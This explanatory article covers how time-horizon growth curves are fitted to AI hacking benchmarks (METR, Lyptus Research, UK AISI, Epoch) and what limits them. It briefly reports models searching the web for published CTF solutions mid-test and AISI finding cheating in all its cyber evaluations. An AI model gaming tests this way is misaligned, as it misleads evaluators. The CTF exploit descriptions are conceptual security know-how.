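# Forecasting AI cyber capability with fitted growth curves

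## What the benchmarks measure and how a growth curve is fitted

AI models can now do part of the work of breaking into computer systems, and several groups measure how fast that ability grows. They give successive models the same set of hacking tasks, turn each model's results into one number, plot the numbers against the models' release dates and fit a curve to the points. Extending the curve past the last point gives a forecast. The best-known series come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and from the research group Lyptus Research. Both use a measure that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced for software tasks in March 2025.

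A fitted curve describes the past, and the people who fitted it may not endorse extending it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calls its fit "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". But AISI publishes the trend to help governments prepare, so readers will extend the curve anyway, and it helps to know what goes into it.

### The tasks and their scores

In an offensive-security task, the model must find a weakness in a target system and exploit it. The tasks in AISI's main suite use small, self-contained setups to test skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Many public benchmarks consist of capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), puzzles in which the player must recover a hidden string called the flag.

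In a simple CTF, a server might encrypt any message a user sends by combining it, byte by byte, with a secret stream of bytes. The server also holds a copy of the flag, which its programmer mistakenly encrypted with the same stream. The player sends a message and compares it with the encrypted version to recover the stream. Applying the stream to the encrypted flag turns it back into readable text, which the player submits for a script to check.

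A language model attempts such a puzzle through a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands and read the output until it submits an answer or uses up its budget. Any run that reaches the flag gets the same score, however clumsy the method. In one CTF that METR used, the model had to open a file in an unknown encoding. Even the best models tried one encoding after another in a Python script, and none ran the standard command that identifies a file's type.

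A model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers run each task several times. METR typically runs each one six to eight times. The success rate on a task is the share of attempts that succeed, and the success rate on a benchmark is the average over its tasks. An average of 50% could mean that the model solves every task half the time, or that it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Actual results fall between these extremes. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

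Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's data for 26 models to test whether repeated attempts at a task behave like independent draws from the fitted success curve. If they did, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. A success rate therefore mostly reflects which tasks a model can do, and chance plays a smaller part than the word "probability" suggests.

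### Why percentages make poor trend data

Plotting benchmark scores directly has a problem, which shows in the results for three sets of tasks in METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). SWAA contains the shortest tasks, single steps that take a person seconds. HCAST contains software, machine-learning and security tasks that take a minute to 30 hours, and RE-Bench contains research problems that take about eight hours.

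| Model | SWAA (seconds) | HCAST (minutes to hours) | RE-Bench (eight hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| o1 | 100% | 54% | 7% |

By GPT-4, SWAA scores were so close to the maximum that no later model, however capable, could raise them by more than two points. Someone who tracked only SWAA would wrongly conclude that progress had nearly stopped. RE-Bench was too hard for earlier models, so its scores did not distinguish GPT-3 from GPT-4. Each benchmark's scores change only while models are within its range of difficulty, so a curve fitted to the percentages reflects that range as much as it reflects the models' capability.

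Percentage scores on different benchmarks also have no common unit. If one model improves from 40% to 60% on an easy CTF benchmark and another improves from 10% to 20% on a hard one, we can't tell from the scores alone which improved more. Benchmark design makes this worse, because many designers deliberately select problems that existing models fail, so a low starting score partly reflects that choice.

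### Stage one: from success rates to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues replaced the percentage with a length of time. They first timed skilled professionals on most of their 170 tasks, recording more than 800 attempts that totalled 2,529 hours. They generally set a task's length to the geometric mean of the successful human times (an average taken on a logarithmic scale, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating). Researchers estimated the length of tasks that had no usable timing. All RE-Bench tasks count as eight hours.

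They then ran each model on the tasks and fitted a curve relating its chance of success to task length. With t for the human time, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(b(log₂ t − log₂ H50)))

The formula has two unknowns for each model, H50 and b. H50 is the 50% time horizon, the task length t at which the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The slope b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Logistic regression finds the values of H50 and b that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Similar tasks form families, and each task in a family of n gets weight 1/√n, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the result.

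The fit uses the base-2 logarithm of task length, log₂ t, because task lengths range from seconds to days. Each time the task length doubles, log₂ t rises by one and the odds of success are divided by the same factor, exp(b). For a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and b = 0.6, the predicted success rate is 65% on one-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks, 35% on four-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks.

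Half the time is a low standard for many purposes, so studies also report the 80% horizon, H80. It follows from the same curve. Setting P to 0.8 requires the exponential term to equal 1/4, so the exponent must be −ln 4, which gives

log₂ H80 = log₂ H50 − ln 4 / b

For the model above, ln 4 / b is 1.386 / 0.6, or 2.31 doublings. Halving the 50% horizon of two hours 2.31 times gives an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes, which is about five times shorter. That ratio is realistic, because Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to b between roughly 0.54 and 0.69.

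Replacing ln 4 with ln(p/(1 − p)) gives the horizon for any other success rate p. The example model's 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, and no existing suite comes close to what measuring one would require. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated that it would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in every bracket of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled.

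The 80% horizon is not a fully separate measurement, because only two parameters describe the whole curve and results at one end move the estimate at the other. In March, METR (2026) showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's record to count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this only improved the record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the fit, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length and 80% at a shorter one.

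One remedy is to give all models the same slope, b. This version predicted results on held-out task families better than any alternative METR tried, and Nguyen and Fithian replicated its advantage over the original fit. With a shared slope, the 50% and 80% horizons differ by the same factor for every model. The two horizons must therefore grow at the same rate, so agreement between their trends is not independent evidence.

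A horizon measures how long a task takes people, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. AISI explains one of its results as meaning that, with 2.5 million tokens (units of text) per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite. This condition matters because the same model can have very different horizons in different kinds of work.

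The conversion to time gives a scale with no upper limit in principle, so GPT-2 and a model from 2026 can both be placed on it, though in practice the longest tasks in the suite limit what testers can measure. The conversion assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228-task suite by letting the data determine the relation between time and difficulty. Difficulty rose close to linearly with the logarithm of time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose at all. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. Their result is for software tasks, and a hacking suite could have a flat stretch somewhere else, or none.

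### Stage two: from horizons to a doubling time

The second stage is simpler. Each frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at its date, now supplies a point with a release date and a horizon. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

log₂ H = a + D / d

Here D is the release date in months, a is a constant, and d is the doubling time, the number of months the fitted horizon takes to double. A straight line on this scale corresponds to exponential growth on a linear scale.

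Their series ran from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, which is nearly twelve doublings in about six years. The regression through all the frontier models gave a doubling time of 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon.

The steady exponential is a finding about the models rather than a product of stage one because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. Summarising it with a straight line is still a choice, which Kwa and colleagues defended on the grounds that the line explained at least 96% of the variation and that twelve models were too few to support a curve with more parameters.

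Reading the line forward takes one more formula. If today's horizon is H0, the fitted trend reaches a target H* after

d × log₂(H* / H0) months

Suppose the horizon is two hours today and doubles every six months. To reach 40 hours, a working week, it must grow 20-fold, which takes 4.32 doublings, or about 26 months.

An error in the starting horizon, H0, shifts the forecast date by the same amount however distant the target is. If the true horizon today were one hour, the wait would grow by one doubling, to 32 months. An error in the doubling time, d, multiplies the whole wait, so its effect grows with the distance to the target. Kwa and colleagues calculated both effects for a target horizon of one working month (167 hours), starting from o1's 39 minutes with a doubling time of 218 days. The target was eight doublings away, or 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon added 0.6 years to that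 wait, while doubling the doubling time added 4.8 years.

This means that a suite that overstates every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope. It also means that a long-range forecast depends almost entirely on d, which varies with the models and tasks included in the fit. In January, with the suite enlarged from 170 tasks to 228, METR (2026) estimated d at 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The change of tasks alone lowered the figure for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper.

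METR published a further update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months and the horizon of the best models at about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. Growth was faster than a forecast from the 2019–2025 line would have suggested. A forecast based only on models since 2024 would have been closer, though it would have used far fewer data points.

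### Where the interval comes from

Published horizons and doubling times usually come with a 95% interval. Most of these intervals are calculated with the bootstrap, which estimates how much the result would vary with a different sample of tasks and attempts. The bootstrap draws tasks at random from the existing data with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then does the same with the attempts on each task and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

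Kwa and colleagues drew 10,000 samples, sampling first families of tasks, then tasks within families, then attempts. Their estimate of 207 days had an interval of 166 to 240 days. AISI resamples tasks and attempts 1,000 times for its horizons.

The intervals for individual models are far wider than the interval for the trend. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's main developers wrote in a January note that they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and METR accordingly advises against treating a 10% or 20% lead of one model over another as meaningful. With the larger suite, the interval for the same model narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and just over 12 hours.

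The slope of the fitted line can be fairly certain even when each model's horizon is uncertain, because the errors are correlated. If the sample happens to contain easy tasks, every model's estimated horizon rises, which lifts the line without changing its slope much.

The interval accounts only for errors that resampling can simulate. Every resample goes through the same formulas, so a mistake in the formulas affects all of them and does not widen the interval. In early 2026, METR found that an unintended penalty term in its code had been flattening the success curves. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The interval also does not account for systematic errors in the human times or important differences between the suite and real attacks.

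The interval for the growth curve also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Putting the ends of Kwa and colleagues' interval for the doubling time into the forecast formula gives 3.6 to 5.3 years for the eight doublings needed to reach a one-month horizon. But the method fitted a straight line on the logarithmic scale to each of the 10,000 resamples, so if growth speeds up or levels off, the true date can fall well outside that range. Kwa and colleagues attributed most of the uncertainty in their own extrapolation to future changes in the trend and to doubts about whether the tasks represent real work, neither of which their interval includes.

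## Trends fitted to public hacking benchmarks

In July 2025, four months after METR published its method, software engineer Sean Peters applied it to hacking in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters 2025). He estimated that the best models had a 50% time horizon of six minutes, with a doubling time of about five months. He funded the work himself as a hobby and called the result a rough research note. The work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, which published a larger study in April 2026. Lyptus estimated a 50% horizon of about three hours, with a doubling time of 9.8 months for the trend since 2019 and 5.7 months for the trend since 2024.

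### Peters's study of July 2025

Fitting a success curve requires some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. A series that runs from 2019 to 2025 therefore needs a very wide range of difficulty, so Peters combined 552 tasks from five datasets. He wrote the 200 easiest himself, a set called CyBashBench, and they take an expert between one and 30 seconds. In some, the model must write a terminal command that does what an English sentence describes. In others, it fills in a missing option or picks the right command out of four. Another 162 tasks, from NL2Bash, also require terminal commands and take up to four minutes. About two-thirds of the suite therefore tests command-line fluency, a skill hackers need, rather than hacking itself.

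The other 190 tasks are CTFs. InterCode-CTF supplied 100 beginners' puzzles, NYU CTF supplied 50 from a competition for university students, and Cybench supplied 40 from international competitions. In one Cybench task, a server keeps a compact record of the keys it has stored. The player has to work out how the record is built, store one key, and then gain administrator access with a second key that the record wrongly shows as already stored. The first team to solve it needed about seven and a half hours. Peters used such first-solve times for Cybench and estimated the rest, mostly with an AI model's help.

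Each model had one attempt at each task. In the CTFs it could run commands inside an isolated container, with a limit of 15 tool calls (requests to run a command or other tool) for InterCode-CTF and 25 for the other two. For the terminal tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini judged whether the model's answer did the same thing as the correct command.

Peters tested nine models and fitted the trend to the seven he considered state of the art: GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. His versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 can only continue text, so he gave them zero on every CTF without running them. He considered this fair, and it probably was, but the early part of the trend therefore depends entirely on terminal commands.

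The six-minute horizon was about a tenth of what METR had found for software tasks. Peters suggested that hacking may suit models less well, because one wrong step can ruin an exploit and the target gives little feedback. The human times may also have lowered the estimate. The Cybench times, his main reference point for estimating the other CTFs, came from elite competition teams, who solve puzzles faster than the professionals METR hired. When a reader raised this, Peters agreed that it could account for a significant part of the gap. If the human times were all too short by the same factor, the doubling time would be unaffected.

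The horizons for individual models are noisy. For example, the small, cheap o4-mini ranked slightly above both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters checked the logs, found no obvious grading errors, and concluded that o4-mini had solved a few extra tasks by luck. With one attempt per task and few tasks longer than ten minutes, a handful of lucky successes can reorder the best models.

Luck should affect old and new models alike, but memorised answers may help newer models more. Peters thought it nearly certain that many of the tasks were in the models' training data. Players publish solutions to old CTFs, so a model trained later has had more chance to learn them, which would make the trend look steeper than it is. He had no measure of how much this affected his data. He also found models searching the web for published solutions during the test and had to restrict their network access to stop it.

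Peters wrote that at a five-month doubling time the horizon could reach a full week in a little over five years. The forecast formula gives a shorter time. Growing from six minutes to a calendar week takes 10.7 doublings, or about 4.5 years. If a week means 40 hours of work, it takes 8.6 doublings, or 3.6 years. Reaching 40 hours would take just over five years at METR's doubling time of seven months, so he may have mixed the two rates, though he doesn't show the calculation. He also described the two rates as almost matching, but over five years, doubling every five months multiplies a horizon by about 4,100, while doubling every seven months multiplies it by about 380.

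### Why an R-squared of 0.94 says little about the future

Peters reported an R-squared of 0.94 for his trend line, meaning that the line accounts for 94% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. An R-squared of 1 would mean that every model fell exactly on the line, so 0.94 seems like strong support for steady exponential growth.

But the horizons rose by a factor of thousands over the period, and almost any upward-sloping line will account for most of a rise that large. If the horizons of Peters's seven models had doubled every five months until June 2024 and then stopped growing, a straight line through them would have an R-squared of 0.98, which is higher than the real one, and a doubling time of 5.8 months. If growth had instead become twice as fast in June 2024, the R-squared would be 0.99. These two values alone don't show that growth stopped in one case and doubled its speed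 in the other.

The spacing of the models makes this worse. Three of the seven date from March 2022 or earlier and four from June 2024 or later, with none in the 27 months between. Peters wanted to include GPT-4 and early versions of Claude and Gemini, but their developers appeared to have withdrawn them from public use. With the points in two clusters, the slope mostly reflects the difference between the clusters' averages, and the fit provides very little evidence about whether growth was steady between them.

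The earliest point is also much less certain than it looks on the chart. Extending a five-month doubling time back from six minutes in June 2025 to November 2019, the date Peters used for GPT-2, gives a horizon of about 0.03 seconds. The shortest task in the suite takes one second. If GPT-2 is anywhere near the line, its horizon comes from extending a success curve far below the shortest task, to a time too short for a person to do anything at a terminal.

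### The Lyptus Research study of April 2026

Peters's note attracted funding, including a first grant from a METR researcher who admired it. Peters later wrote on the grant's Manifund page, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, that the follow-up study cost about $70,000. Most of that went to salaries, and about $10,000 each went to running the models and paying the human experts.

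Lyptus Research's *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons* kept the five benchmarks from 2025 and added two, because until then every long task had been a CTF. CVE-Bench uses real, publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in web applications, and CyberGym requires the model to write an input that triggers a known memory error in a real program. The full study used 291 tasks and gave each model two million tokens per task. Lyptus advertised for security professionals to do paid work on tasks matched to their skills, and the ten who took part helped calibrate the task times.

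Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes the main results. The 50% horizon was 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months across frontier models released since 2019, and every 5.7 months across those released since 2024. The two newest frontier models were above both trend lines.

It's tempting to join the two studies into one series, but they don't measure on the same scale. Going from six minutes in June 2025 to 3.2 hours in February 2026 would take five doublings in eight months, or one every seven weeks. Lyptus's own trend since 2024 implies something like an hour for the best models of mid-2025, when Peters had found six minutes. Lyptus had replaced the limit on tool calls with a generous token budget, and it had also changed the task times. An unsigned summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, lists the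 range of times for each benchmark, which can be set beside the ranges that Peters used:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Peters, 2025 | Lyptus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | Very short terminal commands | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash | English sentence to terminal command | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18.3 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF | CTFs for beginners | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41.3 minutes |
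| NYU CTF | CTFs for university students | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35.4 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| Cybench | CTFs from international competitions | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37.4 minutes to 6.3 hours |
| CVE-Bench | Known vulnerabilities in web applications | not used | 2.4 to 4.6 hours |
| CyberGym | Inputs that trigger memory errors | not used | 2.8 to 6.5 hours |

The two studies didn't use exactly the same tasks from each benchmark, so the ranges are only roughly comparable. Still, the easy tasks clearly have much longer times in 2026, while the longest tasks have similar or shorter ones. Old models' horizons depend on the easy tasks, so longer times for only those tasks raise the old models' horizons more than the new models' and flatten the trend line.

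The study includes only bounded offensive tasks whose results a script or grader can check, and a real operation involves much more. Lyptus regarded its horizons as lower bounds on what early-2026 models could do because the token budget was limited. When it reran GPT-5.3 Codex's failed tasks with ten million tokens, the horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, which is longer than any task in the suite.

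Even at two million tokens, the suite has little room left to measure further progress. Its longest tasks take just under seven hours, about twice the best horizon, so at the recent pace a new frontier model would reach that length within about six months. Success rates on individual benchmarks were already close to the maximum. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI reported 40% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 80% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later.

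Lyptus Research published its dataset on Hugging Face, with more material on GitHub, so others can refit the curves. The group needs funding to keep extending the series. After publication, it announced in *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia* that it had run out of funds. A bridge grant has since covered the shortfall, and the group says it is still working on evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

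### How the start date changes the doubling time

Clark lists 15 models in the Lyptus study. Three of them are GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-3.5 (2022), and the other twelve came out in 2024 or later. The two published doubling times differ only because one includes the three older models and the other doesn't. The doubling time is 9.8 months with them and 5.7 months without them, and the tasks, the scoring and the other models' results are the same in both cases.

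Three points can have this much influence because they are years away from the 2024–2026 cluster, and in a straight-line fit, a point's influence on the slope grows with its distance from the average date.

The longer trend's 9.8-month doubling time averages a slow early period with a later one that was about twice as fast, so it describes neither very well. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives GPT-2 a horizon of 30 seconds in the Lyptus study. Working back from 3.2 hours at the recent pace puts the frontier at about 12 minutes in early 2024. That is between four and five doublings in a little more than four years, or roughly one a year.

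Peters's study gives some reason to worry that Lyptus found an acceleration only because it placed the old models too high. Peters used the same three early models and found a five-month doubling time over the whole period, which leaves no obvious need for an acceleration. The two studies seem to differ enormously on GPT-2, which Lyptus places at 30 seconds, about a thousand times longer than the 0.03 seconds that Peters's line implies. If GPT-2 was exactly on his line, moving it to 30 seconds and leaving the other six points alone would lengthen his doubling time from 5 months to about 8.6. Most of the gap between the two long-run trends could therefore come from where each study placed this one 2019 model, which depends on how long an expert takes to type a short command.

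The evidence for a real acceleration comes mostly from METR's software series, which is also much steeper for models since 2024 and has measured human times for many of its tasks. The series share models and a method, so they aren't fully independent, but the same measurement error is unlikely to appear in both terminal commands and software engineering. Three old models are too few to be certain, but a speed-up since 2024 is the more likely explanation.

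The forecast also depends on the trend's start date. From 3.2 hours, a 40-hour working week is 3.6 doublings away. The trend since 2024 reaches it after 21 months, in autumn 2027, while the trend since 2019 takes 36 months and reaches it in early 2029. The two trends reach a working month in autumn 2028 and autumn 2030, respectively.

The shorter trend is probably the better guide to the next year or so, since GPT-2's skill with terminal commands has little bearing on how today's developers improve their models. But that trend covers only about two years, and a forecaster who picks the start date after seeing where the points bend will usually get a good fit whether or not the new pace lasts. A confidence interval for one start date does not include the uncertainty from choosing that date. Publishing both figures, as Lyptus did, at least lets readers see how much the start date changes the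 estimate.

### The lag of open-weight models

Lyptus also estimated how far open-weight models trail the frontier. This gap matters for security because anyone can run an open-weight model on their own hardware, where its developer can't monitor use or cut off an attacker. The most recent open-weight model in the study, GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. Lyptus took this to suggest, in a passage quoted by Clark, that frontier hacking ability "may diffuse into open-weight form on relatively short timelines".

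The lag happens to equal the doubling time since 2024, so on that trend a model with this lag has about half the frontier's horizon. Even if the lag in months stays constant, the gap in hours grows as the frontier's horizon lengthens. The gap is an hour and a half when the frontier's horizon is three hours, and 20 hours when it is 40.

One model is weak evidence for a general lag, but a later comparison by AISI also supports one. On 70 of AISI's own short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which had come out four months earlier. AISI allowed five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which differs from Lyptus's conditions. Both estimates concern models from the same company, so they don't show how quickly other open-weight developers catch up.

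### A trend without human times

Some of the problems with the Peters and Lyptus trends come from the task times, which a trend doesn't have to use. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by the research group Epoch AI, instead combines scores from about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index. Most of these benchmarks test how well models construct exploits. The method adapts Epoch's general capabilities index, which infers each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR's method uses human working time.

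The index avoids errors in human completion times, but its points have no everyday meaning, whereas an official who hears that a model has a three-hour horizon has some idea what that means. Epoch therefore expresses a model's lead in months, the time the trend line would take to reach the same score.

Epoch found a linear trend since early 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, was about seven months ahead of that trend, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Lyptus's published results stop at models from February 2026, so they don't include a horizon for either model.

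## Trends fitted to the UK AI Security Institute's private tasks

AISI fits its trend to tasks whose details it keeps secret, so models can't have learned the answers from solutions that players posted online. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon on these tasks doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months. Much of the difference probably comes from where each fit starts rather than from progress speeding up over that winter.

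### The narrow cyber suite

By July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had 96 narrow cyber tasks, which cover vulnerability research, reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a subset of 70 that it uses to compare new models with old ones. Of those 70, 18 suit a person with a technical background but little security experience, 25 require one to three years of security experience, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten.

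Estimating a time horizon also requires knowing how long each task takes a human expert. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. Models run in a simple scaffold with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps results comparable over time. For results published in April 2026, AISI averaged ten runs for models up to Claude Opus 4 and five for models from GPT-5 onwards.

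The simple scaffold lowers scores. For the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, which raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. If newer models gain more from a good scaffold than older ones, testing them all with a simple one also makes the trend look flatter.

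AISI keeps its tasks secret, so newer models have no published solutions to memorise, whereas memorisation is one of the main doubts about the public benchmarks. The secrecy is incomplete, because AISI tests many models through their developers' servers, which receive the task text.

Keeping the tasks private also doesn't stop a model from cheating during a test. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Outsiders can't read the runs to judge how much this affected the horizons.

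Only AISI can refit its curves with different task times or start dates, whereas anyone can do this with the Lyptus curves. AISI has released the software framework it uses to build and run tasks, but not the high-risk tasks themselves, and its December report did not name the models on its charts.

### From eight months to 4.7

The November 2025 estimate of the doubling time was eight months at both 50% and 80% reliability. AISI published the 50% estimate in the December report and reported that the horizon had grown from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025. Those figures are too imprecise to calculate the doubling time. Growth from exactly ten minutes to an hour over 28 months would mean a doubling time of about 11 months. A doubling time of eight months would require an 11-fold rise over the same period, for example from six minutes to 68.

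AISI called its eight-month doubling time an estimated upper bound, so the true figure could be lower. One possible reason is that AISI tested updated versions of some pre-2025 models but plotted them at the original release dates. If the updated versions were stronger, this raised the early part of the line and made the slope too shallow.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models trained to work through a problem step by step before answering). It published the estimate in May. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, and reaching an eight-hour working day from there takes 4.9 doublings. That is 39 months at the older rate and 23 at the newer one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, have since exceeded both trends.

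AISI describes the newer figure as an acceleration but does not break down the causes. The change from 50% to 80% can't explain it, since the November estimate was the same at both levels. The models did change, because the December report covers releases only up to October 2025 and the February fit could include several months more. The task times may have changed too. AISI based the December chart on experts' estimates, but by May it had measured times for over a third of the tasks.

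The start date alone could explain the whole difference. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months from September 2024 to July 2025, it doubled just over twice in that period. An average doubling time of eight months over the full 28 months gives 3.5 doublings, which would leave only about 1.4 for the first 18 months, or one every 13 months. AISI could then have got 4.7 months from the data it already had in 2025 by dropping everything before the reasoning models.

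The start date had a similar effect in the Lyptus study, and AISI's two figures probably differ for much the same reason. If so, the acceleration would still be real, but it would have begun in late 2024, and the difference between the two estimates would be little evidence of whether progress sped up between November and February. AISI could settle this by fitting the same models from both start dates.

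### Removing one model at a time

AISI acknowledges that it fitted the trend to only a small number of models. It tested whether the result depended on any one of them by leaving out each model in turn and refitting the line, using only models from before Mythos Preview. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Even with the most influential model removed, the horizon still grows between five-fold and eight-fold a year, so the trend is very unlikely to depend on one odd result. If a model had scored well by luck on a few tasks, removing it would have moved the fitted line noticeably, especially if it came first or last in the series.

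The range from 4.1 to 5.0 months is much too narrow to serve as a confidence interval, because any two of the refits share all but two of the models and are bound to agree closely. A standard correction, the jackknife, scales up the spread between the refits to estimate the standard error. If AISI had used eight models, for instance, and the refits were spread evenly across the range, the standard error would be about 0.8 months. The 95% interval would then run from roughly three months to six, which still excludes eight months.

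Removing one model at a time also doesn't reveal errors that several models share. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out in the same month and did about equally well on AISI's tasks. If both are in the fit, removing one barely changes the fitted line, because the other has a similar date and result. And if the times for the hardest tasks are too long, the horizons of all the strongest models are too long, so the slope is too steep whichever model AISI removes. Removing the earliest model does test the effect of the start date, but it moves that date by only one release.

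### The comparison with METR's software data

METR's software series provides an outside check. AISI took METR's 80% horizons for frontier models from o1-preview onwards and estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. The comparison is fair because AISI's own fit uses the same threshold and starting period. The 4.2-month estimate falls within the range AISI found by removing one model at a time.

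The doubling time of 4.2 months is longer than METR's own figure of 89 days, or 2.9 months. METR's figure was for the 50% horizon of models since the beginning of 2024, and METR calculated it before correcting its coding error. Such differences can move the doubling time by more than a month, even with a single organisation's data.

The agreement between 4.2 and 4.7 makes it unlikely that AISI's result comes from something unusual about its private tasks or from its experts' time estimates. It is weaker evidence against errors from what the two series share, including the method of calculating a horizon and many of the models. Software engineering and hacking are also related skills, so training a model to write better code will probably improve both.

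### The estimate at a larger token budget

AISI returned to time horizons in the summer of 2026 with *More compute, more capability*. For models from the previous year, the time-horizon trend was about 60% steeper when each model could use 50 million tokens per task than when it could use 2.5 million. If the doubling time at the smaller token budget was still 4.7 months, it would be about 2.9 months at the larger one. The 80% horizon at the frontier was roughly two hours with the smaller budget and 14 hours with the larger.

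I would be wary of the 14 hours.

The longest task in the suite, as AISI described it in May, takes 12 hours, so the estimate is longer than any task the models attempted. AISI fitted these horizons with a penalised logistic regression, which discourages extreme values and so gives a finite estimate even when a model solves nearly every task. The strength of the penalty affects that estimate, as it did in METR's coding error.

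No later post on AISI's blog gives a new doubling time, as of late October 2026. AISI's newest cyber results, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), come from a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which models attempt a multi-step attack. AISI calls the rate of progress since April "striking" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

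### Measuring the open-weight lag in months

AISI also uses its tasks to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It finds the closed frontier model that performs about as well as an open-weight model and counts the months between their release dates. On a chart of capability against release date, this gap is the horizontal distance between the two groups, whereas the vertical distance is the difference in their scores on a given day.

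In July 2026 this gave a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. The four-month figure comes from GLM-5.2, which matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels of the narrow tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The matches stayed the same when AISI raised the budget to 50 million tokens and used all 96 tasks.

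The seven-month figure comes from cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few cyber ranges. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on them than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and itself behind the frontier, so DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on this test exceeds the headline range.

A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that open-weight models are closer in capability. If the frontier's horizon doubles every d months, a lag of L months means that it is 2^(L/d) times the open-weight model's horizon. The same lag therefore stands for a larger gap when the frontier is moving faster:

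| Lag | Ratio of horizons if the frontier doubles every 8 months | Ratio if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 1.7 to 2.4 | 2.4 to 4.4 |
| 4 to 7 months (July 2026) | 1.4 to 1.8 | 1.8 to 2.8 |

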